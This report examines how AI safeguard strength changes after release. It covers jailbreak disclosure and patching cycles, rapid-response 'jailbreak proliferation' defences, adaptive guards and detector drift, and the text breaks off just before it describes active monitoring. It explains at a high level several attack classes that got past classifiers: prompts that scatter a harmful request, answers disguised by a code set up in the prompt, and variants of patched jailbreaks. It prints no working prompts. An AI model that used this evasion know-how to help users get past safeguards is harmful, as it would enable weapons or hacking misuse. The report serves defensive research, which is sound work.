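# Jailbreak patching and changing safeguard strength in AI misuse risk estimates

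## What makes a safeguard's strength change after release?

Safeguards are the measures companies use to stop their publicly available AI models from helping with harmful requests, such as requests for weapon instructions or for code to break into a computer network. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking. Developers fear this kind most because, once found, it can be reused for later requests.

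A safeguard weakens when someone finds a working jailbreak and recovers when the developer patches the jailbreak, until someone finds another. Anyone estimating how much misuse a model will cause needs to know how strong its safeguards are over a whole year, and a test on one day provides only part of that information.

### The layers, and how fast each can change

Developers stack several safeguards so that if one fails, others can still prevent misuse. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this defence-in-depth. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models launched in July 2026, describes a typical stack. OpenAI trains the main model to refuse prohibited requests. During a conversation, separate models called classifiers check inputs or outputs and block harmful ones. Other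 automated systems look for suspicious patterns across an account's conversations, and the company can restrict or ban the account. Only vetted users can access the most sensitive capabilities. No layer catches everything. On a deliberately hard test set, OpenAI's real-time monitoring flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

Access limits and account rules are the quickest to change because they require no training. When the US government put export controls on two Anthropic models on June 12, 2026, the company suspended both for all users because the order took effect immediately (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Classifiers are small, so a developer can in principle retrain one in hours or days. Changing refusal training takes weeks or months, because the developer has to train a new version of the main model and then check everything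 else it does.

Classifier updates can take longer than the training alone. The June order followed a report by Amazon researchers of a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic announced a new classifier to counter that method 18 days after the order, but did not say how much of that time went into training. A later rewrite of the same model's biology classifier took "several weeks", according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Much of the work went into rewriting the rules that separate permitted from forbidden content, asking experts for comments, producing new training data and checking the result, rather than into training itself. This update was planned rather than urgent, so it is a poor guide to how quickly the company could act in a hurry. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as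 soon as it confirms the severity.

### The cycle of discovery, fix and variant

1. Someone finds a jailbreak. Nobody has touched the system, but protection falls, so far only against the finder.

2. The jailbreak stays private or spreads. A private jailbreak lowers protection against few people, but it can do so for a long time, because the developer does not know that there is anything to fix. Some finders hoard theirs for exactly this reason, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a reprint from The New York Times. A jailbreak on social media lowers protection against everybody, though the developer can read the post too. Other finders try to report theirs, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that the routes for doing so are bad. Many developers have no official channel for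 jailbreaks, and most existing channels demand broad non-disclosure agreements, so many finders publish on X instead. Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in October 2025 and got only an automated reply.

3. The developer detects it, through a report, its own testing or odd patterns of use. Protection against the jailbreak itself stays low. It rises against particular people if the developer bans the accounts that it caught.

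4. The developer builds and tests a fix. Protection is still low for everyone else. OpenAI describes this stage as reproducing the jailbreak, mitigating it and testing again. Some reports never get this far, or not soon. The security firm LayerX told Anthropic about a simple way to make Claude attack a computer network, and weeks later it still worked, as The Spokesman-Review reported; closing it might also have stopped companies from testing their own defences.

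5. The fix goes live. Protection rises, at least against the technique in question. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocked the technique that Amazon had reported in over 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless coding requests.

6. Attackers try variants. Protection falls again if one of them works. How often this happens depends on whether the fix covers one prompt or the whole class of attack, and rapid response methods, which retrain the defence on many generated variants of a few observed jailbreaks, aim at the class.

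The exposure window is the time from when a potential misuser first has a working jailbreak until the fix is live for all users. For a model whose weights anyone can download, the window never closes. The developer no longer hosts the model and cannot patch it, as AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out. (AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models.)

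OpenAI went through several rounds of finding and patching jailbreaks before it launched GPT-5.6. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU-hours. The best attack from that search barely reduced the model's capability. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and further mitigations reduced this to 0%. That result covered only one known attack. AISI, which was also testing the system, found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

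### Changes that start with the developer or the public

A new model version can weaken one layer of safeguards while the developer strengthens another. On OpenAI's test of refusals for the most severe biology requests, GPT-5.4 gave a safe response 96.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 95.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the new family, 94.3%. Between GPT-5.5 and Sol, the share of harmless biology requests that the model answered properly rose from 91.7% to 98.9%. Meanwhile, the cyber safeguards around Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It is hard to tell from these figures alone whether the system as a whole got stronger.

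AISI found little sign that more capable models are harder to fool. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even become easier to attack if it can process forms of communication that its weaker monitor cannot.

Developers also loosen thresholds on purpose. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, then narrowed the classifier in August 2026. In its tests, this cut the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model by about 85%, and the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research requests. The change probably still weakened the safeguard somewhat. Anthropic says its cyber classifiers block many requests that are almost certainly harmless to create a safety margin,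 which minor jailbreaks can enter without reaching the dangerous material behind it. A smaller margin makes that material easier to reach, unless the classifier has become better at distinguishing harmless requests from dangerous ones, as Anthropic says it has.

New features have a similar effect, since each one gives an attacker another thing to try. AISI lists web search, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and access to fine-tuning among the changes that should prompt a new evaluation after release. It also lists outside discoveries, including new ways around safeguards, which can weaken a system even if the developer hasn't changed it.

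The number of people trying to break a safeguard also grows after release. Four private red-teaming organisations (specialists who attack a system to find its flaws) tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month before launch, alongside AISI and OpenAI's own staff. After launch, anyone with an account could try. OpenAI had let its testers read the monitor's reasoning and see classifier verdicts in real time, which ordinary users can't do. But there are vastly more users than testers, they try odd ideas, and they have no deadline. Some will report what they find, which helps the developer, though usually only after protection has dropped.

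### Where safeguard strength enters a risk estimate

A quantitative estimate of misuse risk multiplies three quantities:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Safeguards mainly lower a misuser's chance of success by withholding help they need. They also reduce the number of attempts, because some people give up after a few refusals or a ban. An uplift model also compares the result with what would happen if the AI system did not exist.

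A hypothetical example shows why the date matters. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts a year, each success causes $1 million in damage, and the chance of success is 0.1% when the safeguards hold and 2% when a universal jailbreak is in circulation. If the safeguards hold all year, the expected harm is $1 million. If a jailbreak circulates for a tenth of the year and the attempts are evenly spread, the expected harm is $2.9 million, of which $2 million comes from the period when the jailbreak is circulating. An estimate based only on the safeguards' strength when they hold would be too low by almost a factor of three.

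This arithmetic suits one-off harm, which needs only a few answers from the model. Someone who wants instructions for a homemade bomb may need only one conversation, so a fix the next morning comes too late. Campaign harm needs sustained access over days or months. A group trying to grow a dangerous virus will have experiments fail and come back for advice many times, so each fix or ban interrupts the work, and a jailbreak that lasts one afternoon helps the group very little.

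OpenAI's threat models rely heavily on the difference between one-off and universal jailbreaks. In biology, the company is less worried about a single response getting past one layer of safeguards, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting. In cybersecurity, it expects serious help to take dozens to hundreds of turns, and needing a separate jailbreak for each would greatly increase the attacker's effort. A universal jailbreak removes that obstacle for as long as it works. This reasoning is plausible, but it gives little reassurance about harm from a single jailbroken response.

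### Two common scores, and how they have moved

Most published measures of safeguard strength describe how one version of a system performed against the attacks known at the time. The most common is attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain the harmful answer. It does not cover attacks the testers did not think of or measure how much work the successful attempts took. It also depends on which safeguard layers are switched on. For instance, OpenAI's standard jailbreak evaluation tests the main model without the production classifiers. Even when a jailbreak succeeds, the answer may be wrong or useless to a novice.

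The other score measures effort, as the number of hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The best-known figures come from AISI, which compared two unnamed leading systems released six months apart in 2024–2025. In tests concerning biological misuse, the earlier system took 10 minutes of expert time to jailbreak and the later one took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, although the finished attacks performed similarly. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

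The fortyfold rise in expert time is real progress, but it is partly due to a difference in the attacks. The expert broke the earlier system with a vulnerability that was already public, whereas the later one required a new attack. The later system would also take only minutes to break once somebody published a jailbreak that worked on it. Expert hours measure the time needed to find the first jailbreak. They leave out how much effort the next person needs, how long the jailbreak keeps working, and whether the developer would have banned the attacker along the way. They are also a poor guide to novices, who AISI expects would need far longer to develop such an attack.

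The improvement was also uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a 2025 talk, Xander Davies of AISI reported that experts needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. Davies called expert time a "pretty rough metric". He attributed the gains to targeted investment by companies, and said his team had developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress.

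In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which may make expert hours a less useful measure of safeguard strength. The GPT-5.6 results from that summer do not extend the earlier comparison, because they concern cyber requests and testers with unusual access. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in its launch month and found no universal jailbreak below an estimated cost of $14,000. AISI's testers, who could see inside the safeguards, had often needed only hours.

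## How can a defence block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few?

A developer who has just caught a jailbreak usually has only a handful of prompts to work from, and sometimes just one. Blocking only those exact prompts does little good, because the finder can quickly reword them. To block the rewordings too, the developer has to predict them from those few examples. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed having a language model write the variants in advance and training the defence on them. Anthropic later adopted the method.

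Peng and colleagues suggest that developers watch for new jailbreaks and fix them fast, instead of trying to resist every possible one from the start, because that approach has a poor record. Attackers have publicly broken even state-of-the-art defences within hours of release. One of these was representation rerouting, which alters a model's internal processing to stop it from producing harmful output. Research on image classifiers had similar results. After a decade of work and thousands of papers on stopping small changes to a picture from fooling a classifier, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini saw only "limited progress". New defences often fell to existing attacks once someone had tuned the attacks properly.

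This argument shows that fixed defences have been weak, but not that patching is strong. A developer can use both, and a good fixed defence makes patching easier because fewer new jailbreaks get through.

Patching also depends on noticing the jailbreak. The paper assumes that a developer can recognise a harmful answer after the model has sent it, but can't block it while the model is writing. Users won't wait for a slow, expensive check or a human reviewer before each reply, but either could go through yesterday's conversations. The assumption about real-time blocking was out of date within months, when *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a classifier that checks an answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Checks after the fact can still be more accurate because they face looser limits on time and computing power, according to Anthropic's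 *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). But if an attacker disguises the answer well enough to fool those checks too, and nobody reports the jailbreak, the developer has no example to learn from.

### How one jailbreak becomes a thousand

Peng and colleagues call their technique jailbreak proliferation. For their most successful defence, it works like this:

1. The developer observes one successful jailbreak.

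2. A separate language model reads it and summarises its strategy.

3. The same model writes new prompts that follow the strategy but ask for other harmful things. The researchers ran 1,000 attempts per strategy and spread them evenly over different requests.

4. The developer adds an equal number of harmless prompts, so that the defence also learns what to let through.

5. The developer retrains the defence on the mixture, then sets its blocking threshold so that the overall refusal rate stays where it was.

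The variants use the same strategy to make different requests, so the strategy is the most reliable feature for a classifier to detect.

To test whether the variants mattered, the researchers instead trained on the observed jailbreak repeated until the dataset was just as large. Attacks on the best defence then succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% when it was trained on 1,000 variants per strategy. Both figures are averages over the strategies the defence had seen and altered versions of them. Since the datasets were the same size, the gain must come from the variety of the examples rather than extra training. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less. Switching from the weakest model to the strongest cut the success rate by about 40%, and some stronger models did worse than weaker ones.

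Some of the variants were flawed. In one published example, the model was supposed to write a prompt asking for a bomb but wrote one asking for a device to warn the neighbourhood of an emergency. The defence then trains on a harmless request labelled as harmful. The method worked despite such errors, but they could make the defence more likely to flag harmless prompts that resemble the attack.

### Five defences against six attacks

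Peng and colleagues tried five ways of using the generated examples:

- Regular expressions, which are text patterns. A language model writes patterns that match the jailbreaks, and the system blocks any prompt that matches one.
- Guard fine-tuning, which gives an existing classifier further training on the jailbreaks and the harmless prompts.
- An embedding classifier. This turns each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a simple statistical model sorts the lists into harmful and harmless.
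- A few-shot guard, which receives the five most similar known jailbreaks alongside each new prompt and needs no retraining.
- A defence prompt. A language model writes a reminder that the system attaches to the user's message, to steer the main model away from complying.

To compare them, the researchers built RapidResponseBench, which measures how well a defence works after it has seen a few examples of an attack. It uses six published attack strategies: PAIR, ReNeLLM, Skeleton Key, many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo and Cipher. Each has a "seen" version, which supplies the defence's examples, and an altered version, which appears only in the test. An altered Cipher attack, for instance, uses a different encoding. The harmful requests come from AdvBench, a standard collection, with 100 for training and a different 100 for each of the two tests. The attacks target GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B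 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, each with Meta's Llama Guard 2 screening the prompts. To measure the effect on ordinary users, the researchers counted refusals on WildChat, a collection of real questions to ChatGPT from which its creators had removed inappropriate content.

Guard fine-tuning did best. With one example of each strategy, it cut attack success by 99.6% (more than 240-fold) on seen strategies and by 93.6% (more than 15-fold) on altered ones. Regular expressions also cut attack success more than 15-fold on seen strategies, but did much worse on altered ones, as expected of a defence that matches surface text. The embedding classifier also did much worse on altered attacks. The few-shot guard held up better on these than either, but was weaker overall than guard fine-tuning.

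These are large effects from very little data, but I-have-a-patch is a different situation from a benchmark in several ways.

 

The researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, and no attacker could probe the updated guard and try again. The original guard blocked every many-shot prompt, so the researchers adapted that attack by hand, and a short addition got it past the guard. They report no such attempt against the patched guards. They also warn that attackers who know how the patching works might design attacks around it.

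The benchmark has weaknesses too. Another language model decided which answers counted as harmful, so its mistakes affect every figure. The target models date from 2023 and 2024, and two of them are small. The guard learned all six strategies at once, so the benchmark can't show how well the first patch works after nine more have been added. It also measures how many examples a defence needs but not how long a fix takes. Even if a defence needs only one example, people are exposed while the developer finds that example, tests the fix and releases it.

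### Why the 15-fold cut matters more than the 240-fold one

Once a fix blocks a jailbreak, the obvious next step for an attacker is to alter the jailbreak. The remaining risk therefore depends mostly on how well the fix blocks altered versions.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attack works half the time before the fix. Applying the two measured reductions, the original version would then work 0.2% of the time and an altered version 3.2% of the time. If each try is independent, an attacker needs about 500 tries on average with the original and about 31 with the altered version. Now suppose half of all attempts use the altered version:

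share of attempts that succeed = ½ × 0.2% + ½ × 3.2% = 1.7%

The altered version accounts for about 94% of the successes, so blocking the original perfectly would only lower the total from 1.7% to 1.6%. Halving the altered version's success rate would lower the total to 0.9%. In practice, more than half of determined attackers would probably switch to the altered version.

The risk left by a 3.2% success rate depends on the type of harm. For one-off harm, an attacker needs about 31 tries on average, which isn't much of an obstacle unless the developer bans the account first. For campaign harm, the fix is more effective than you would expect from the raw percentage, because a technique that works on 3% of requests is no longer a universal jailbreak. Someone who needed 100 separate answers would have to make over 3,000 attempts, and each attempt gives the developer another chance to notice.

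The average also doesn't show how poorly the patch does in its weakest case. An attacker doesn't have to pick a strategy at random, and will keep using whichever altered version the patch handles worst.

### Guards that update themselves

*DARWIN* (2026) points out that well-known guards such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma stay fixed after deployment. Several research groups have tried to build guards that can change once deployed.

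The approach that takes the least effort is to look up examples instead of retraining. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) describes a defence that stores known attacks and places the most relevant ones in the model's context, much like the few-shot guard. Its experiments test how many examples the defence needs for a new attack, and whether the lookup finds examples of the right attack. A developer can add an attack to the store almost immediately, but only after somebody has seen it.

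Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to automate the detection of new jailbreaks as well. They showed that a fixed guard can do badly on unfamiliar attacks. Llama Guard caught 72% of plainly worded harmful prompts, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the same prompts when they were disguised with three different jailbreak techniques. Their own guard is a small model that measures how far each prompt lies from the prompts in its original training data. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system treats the prompt as a possible new jailbreak and updates a small part of the guard. It recognised 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks as unfamiliar, and typically needed two update steps to reach its best performance against a new attack. However, the attacks were fixed and already published, and an update step is a unit of training, so the result is little help in estimating how many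 days a real fix would take.

AdaptiveGuard's weak point seems to be its detector. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AdaptiveGuard on six new threats from the customer traffic of Sangfor, a Shenzhen company that sells a guard. Two were forms of misinformation written in ordinary language. Nothing about these prompts looked unusual, so the detector flagged none of them and the guard never adapted. On the other four threats, it flagged only 20–60% of the examples. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor and were comparing AdaptiveGuard with their own system, so they had an interest in the result. Still, the failure makes sense, because a detector that flags unusual prompts will miss harmful ones that look normal.

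Sangfor's system comes closest to a field test of jailbreak proliferation. Its security staff confirm a new threat and collect at least 30 examples. If the threat is a jailbreak, language models then work out the rules the technique uses to disguise a request, and apply them to a stock of harmful and harmless requests to produce about 4,000 training examples. The system automatically removes bad examples, retrains the guard and determines whether it is good enough to release. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language that the example-writing models handled poorly, before the company passed it to its staff.

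The updated guard also improved on public attacks that the researchers had reproduced separately. Its F1 scores, which penalise both missed attacks and false alarms, rose from between 71 and 82 out of 100 to between 92 and 97 for the three jailbreak techniques. This is good evidence that the guard learned the techniques and didn't just memorise Sangfor's traffic. But the 16 hours exclude the time before anyone noticed the threat, the system handles only single exchanges, and the attackers in these tests didn't adapt to the new guard.

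### When more examples aren't enough

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. A model also writes new attacks based on descriptions of known jailbreak techniques. To adapt the classifiers, the company can edit the list or add techniques, then generate new data and retrain. Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques excluded from the training data. The model refused over 95% of the attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them.

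Anthropic made rapid response part of its safety case when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company cites Peng and colleagues, describes proliferation and promises to reinforce its classifiers against new jailbreaks within "days to weeks". It calls this research an important part of why it believes quick fixes are feasible. According to its safeguards report from the same month, adjusting classifiers often takes 1 to 10 days, while an attack that exposes a fundamental weakness may require a new kind of defence, which takes weeks to months.

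Anthropic soon met attacks of the second sort, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two classes of them that got past its earlier system. Reconstruction attacks scatter a harmful request among harmless material, and output obfuscation attacks disguise the model's answer. The earlier system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the answer, and the answer classifier didn't receive the prompt. If the prompt sets up a code, the answer can look harmless on its own. Training the answer classifier on more examples wouldn't fix this, because the information it needs is in the prompt.

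So the company switched to a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. Testers had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system, and found 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. That is about half the rate, though a count of two makes the comparison uncertain. A later version, which adds a check on the model's internal activity that takes little compute, had one in 198,000. But outside experts did find universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

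Both classes of attack gave the attacker worse answers. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues found this only slightly reassuring, because the wide gap between the two attacks suggested that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

### Attackers who respond to the fix

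The hardest test of a patch is an attacker who knows that something has changed and starts again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes an adaptive attack as a loop that proposes attempts, scores them and uses the most promising ones to improve the next. The paper reports that strong adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and that humans are often the most effective attackers. For a guard that learns, the equivalent test is to run this loop again after the final update.

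*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) did this for a guard that protects AI agents equipped with add-on skills. Its attackers got the same budget as before and three rounds of refinement against the finished guard. The guard worked best against privacy and data leaks, where it cut attack success about fivefold, from 43.3% to 8.3%. In the hardest category, it cut success by less than a fifth, from 53.3% to 43.3%. These are attacks on agents, so the figures can't simply replace the 15-fold cut in *Rapid Response*, but they are a reason to treat that cut as optimistic when attackers adapt.

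*Rapid Response* claimed that a few examples are enough to train a classifier against a known technique and its close relatives, and that claim has held up. Sangfor's results on live traffic and the held-out tests at Anthropic both support it. There is much less evidence that patching can keep up with people who adapt to each patch. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) also predicts that regular retraining will do poorly if an entirely new technique suddenly appears.

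### What repeated patching costs

Each patch can make the system refuse more harmless requests. A regular-expression filter blocks any prompt that matches one of its patterns, so a new pattern can add false refusals but never remove one. Retraining a classifier can do better because it can also correct old mistakes.

All five of Peng and colleagues' methods raised refusals on WildChat, and guard fine-tuning raised them least. That result probably makes guard fine-tuning look better than it is. Llama Guard 2 had most likely never trained on WildChat, so some of the new training just taught it what WildChat prompts look like. Ordinary questions to a chatbot also rarely resemble jailbreaks, so a guard could learn to block everything written in code, or all role-play, and its refusal rate on WildChat would hardly change.

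Sangfor's data suggest this worry is realistic. On a test of role-play jailbreaks, the company's original guard caught 97.4% of the attacks but also blocked 66.9% of the harmless prompts. After the update, it caught 97.7% of the attacks and blocked only 1.7% of the harmless prompts. The company achieved this partly by putting harmless requests into the same form as the jailbreaks, so that the guard couldn't rely on form alone. The mix of examples also affected false alarms. When the researchers kept only the examples that were difficult for the old guard, the false alarm rate on a different threat, requests for help with gambling, was 8.8% instead of 1.5%.

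Developers can also block more attacks by refusing more requests, which makes an attack success rate hard to interpret on its own. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version, with different rules, added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, and the system of January 2026 refused 0.05% of traffic. Most of that last drop came before the redesign, since the previous generation refused only 0.073% when measured in the same study. These low rates show that stronger protection doesn't have to mean more refusals if the developer has time to rework the system. An urgent patch may not allow that time, and the fix for the Amazon report on Fable 5 flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic tells users of that model that its classifiers may change with feedback and experience, so a harmless request that works now may later stop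 working.

The other main side effect is forgetting. Training a model on new examples can make it worse at things it learned earlier, so patching a new jailbreak might make an older one work again. Yang and colleagues limit this by updating only a small part of their guard. After all its updates, its F1 score was 85% on the kind of prompts it had originally trained on, compared with 80% for Llama Guard after the same treatment. This shows that the guard still handled ordinary prompts, but not that it still detected every earlier jailbreak.

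Sangfor retrains from scratch each time on everything it has kept from earlier rounds, which is more expensive. Over six rounds, the score on the first jailbreak fell only slightly, from 96.7 after the patch for it to 96.2 after the sixth patch, and scores on six general safety benchmarks stayed about the same or rose slightly. The amount of data stays manageable because the company keeps only 50–70% of each new batch, so 15 rounds would add at most 42,000 examples.

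The release rule allows the defence against older threats to weaken gradually. A new version can go live if its score on each older threat is no more than five points below the previous version's, so a score could fall four points in one round and four more in the next. This didn't happen over the six published rounds, but a developer that patches every week for years would need to compare each version with the best past score as well as the latest one.

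## How fast do jailbreak detectors go out of date, and does retraining keep up?

A detector can get worse without being changed, because the prompts it judges drift away from those it was trained on, a problem called distribution shift. The best measurement of how fast this happens comes from *JailbreaksOverTime*, by Julien Piet and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and KACST in Saudi Arabia. Their detector, trained on one month of data, missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own verdicts almost eliminated the decay. This result is encouraging for the kind of jailbreaks people shared online in 2023, but it is much weaker evidence about attackers who change their methods abruptly or on purpose.

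### A partly simulated record of 2023

Measuring how fast detectors go out of date requires dated prompts. AI companies have plenty, but privacy rules stop them from sharing user traffic. So the researchers compiled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, dated from February to December 2023.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted universal jailbreaks and voted on them. The site has closed, but the researchers recovered 188 snapshots of its vote counts from the Internet Archive. Votes show which jailbreaks were popular at a given time but not how often people used them, so the researchers simulated usage by drawing ten jailbreaks for each day. Each draw was equally likely to represent a novice, who picks jailbreaks in proportion to their votes, or an experienced user, who picks them in proportion to how fast their votes are rising. A jailbreak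 enters the simulation on the day it received the most votes.

Another 900 or so come from JailbreakHub, a collection of date-stamped prompts from Discord, Reddit and two other sites. Its labels were poor, and the researchers kept only about a third of the 2,674 distinct prompts they checked that were marked as jailbreaks. Most of the rest were explicit role-play stories that nobody could reuse for a different request. The harmless queries come from WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations that Peng and colleagues also used.

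Most of the jailbreaks were templates with a blank for the harmful request. The researchers filled each blank with a different request from other datasets.

Some of these choices probably make the drift look slower than it was. The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks come from only 74 templates, so each template appears about 40 times on average, and a detector that has learned one gets credit for every repeat. The harmful requests came from the same pool all year, so the detector could also rely on a clue that never changed. The even split between novices and experienced users is a guess, and the mix would have changed faster with more trend-followers.

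### What the 5.5% means

A detector's false negative rate is the share of jailbreaks it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it blocks. The detector gives each prompt a score and blocks those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold reduces the false negative rate but increases the false positive rate. False negative rates from two dates are therefore only comparable if the false positive rate was the same on both.

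The rise to 5.5% was measured at a false positive rate of 0.1%. On the last month of data, the same detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks when its threshold was set to block 1% of harmless prompts. If the threshold had drifted to that level during the year, more than half of the decay would have been hidden, and ordinary users would have had more harmless prompts blocked. For a service with 10 million harmless prompts a day (a made-up figure), moving from 0.1% to 1% means wrongly blocking 100,000 prompts a day instead of 10,000.

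Researchers can hold the false positive rate fixed because they know which prompts in their dataset are harmless. A developer has to choose the threshold in advance, using a sample of harmless prompts. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that the threshold may no longer give the intended false positive rate once ordinary traffic changes. So a live detector can start missing more jailbreaks and blocking more harmless prompts at the same time.

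The direction of the result is more certain than its size. The dataset has about 390 jailbreaks a month, so the detector went from missing about one a month to about 21. Since templates repeat, a couple of unfamiliar ones could explain much of that increase. A low average miss rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because a universal jailbreak that gets past the detector once will probably do so again with a different request. Attackers who have one have no reason to use a jailbreak that the detector catches.

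A developer might not notice that a detector has become less accurate. Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% produces no error message. Someone has to check its classifications against the correct answers, which usually arrive late, if at all, in live safety systems.

### Retraining a detector on its own verdicts

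The obvious remedy is to have people label new prompts every week and retrain on them, but this is expensive. Piet and colleagues tried self-training instead, which works like this:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the researchers train a detector on them. (They used Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model.)

2. The detector labels all of the next week's prompts as jailbreaks or harmless.

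3. The researchers treat those labels as correct and add the prompts to the training data.

4. They retrain the detector on everything collected so far, then use the new version for the following week.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the self-trained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the remaining nine months, compared with about 4% for a detector that was never retrained. A detector retrained with correct labels for every prompt also missed 0.3%, so human labelling after the first month made no measurable difference. In the last month, self-training once a month worked as well as once a week.

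The detector can learn from its own labels because the jailbreaks changed gradually. A slightly altered jailbreak still resembles the old ones, so the detector labels it correctly, but with less confidence. After training on it, the detector is more confident about that version and can recognise one that has changed a bit further. The researchers found that the fixed detector's confidence on jailbreaks declined over the year, but slowly enough for each round of retraining to catch up.

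### Where self-training fails

Self-training did much worse with a poorer start or a weaker model. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed at a 1% false positive rate.

| Set-up | Never retrained | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial labels, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
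| One week of initial labels, monthly retraining | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial labels, retraining every two months | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| TinyLlama, a model about a third of the size | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Llama with only its final layer trained | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

The detector missed at most 0.3% of jailbreaks in every set-up when it was retrained on correct labels, but it often did worse than with no retraining when it learned from its own labels. The researchers ran most of these tests only once, so a difference of half a percentage point could be chance, but the gap between the last two columns is too large and consistent for that. Label accuracy matters most, and frequent retraining helps mainly because it stops the labels from going wrong.

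The researchers also tried to save computing power by retraining the detector on only the half of the prompts where its confidence was lowest. This raised the miss rate from 0.2% to 2.2%. Those prompts would be the most useful if a person labelled them, but the detector is also most likely to mislabel them.

A detector that retrains on its own labels can reinforce its own mistakes. If it labels a new kind of jailbreak as harmless, it trains on that label and becomes more confident that similar prompts are harmless. This has already happened in malware detection. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes DroidEvolver, a system for detecting malicious Android apps that updated itself using its own labels. It appeared to work until a later study tested it with a realistic ratio of harmless to malicious apps, and its performance suddenly collapsed. Even an improved version deteriorated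 quickly when it learned only from its own labels. *ADAPT* also reports that malware changes more than harmless software does, which makes a detector less confident about malware. The paper's own system uses a separate confidence threshold for each class when deciding whether to accept a label.

*JailbreaksOverTime* has the same problem with its ratio as DroidEvolver. Its dataset has one jailbreak for every five harmless prompts, and real traffic has far fewer jailbreaks. When the researchers checked their WildChat sample for hidden jailbreaks, they found 54 in about 19,700 prompts, or 1 in 365. (They only checked prompts that had produced a toxic answer, so there may have been more.) As a rough illustration, suppose a detector with the error rates above, missing 0.3% of jailbreaks and flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts, labels a million prompts with that mix. It would catch about 2,730 jailbreaks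 but also flag about 1,000 harmless prompts, so over a quarter of its new jailbreak examples would be wrong. If only 1 prompt in 10,000 were a jailbreak, about ten in every eleven would be wrong. In the benchmark, the same error rates produce only about 20 wrong examples alongside 3,900 right ones.

This doesn't prove that self-training would collapse on real traffic, because a developer could have people check everything the detector flags. But the main attraction of self-training was that it avoided human labour, and this checking would require it.

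### Testing what a prompt does

Piet and colleagues expected self-training to fail against completely new techniques, so they built a second method, active monitoring, which doesn't depend on what a jailbreak looks like. Instead, it tests directly whether a suspected jailbreak is universal:

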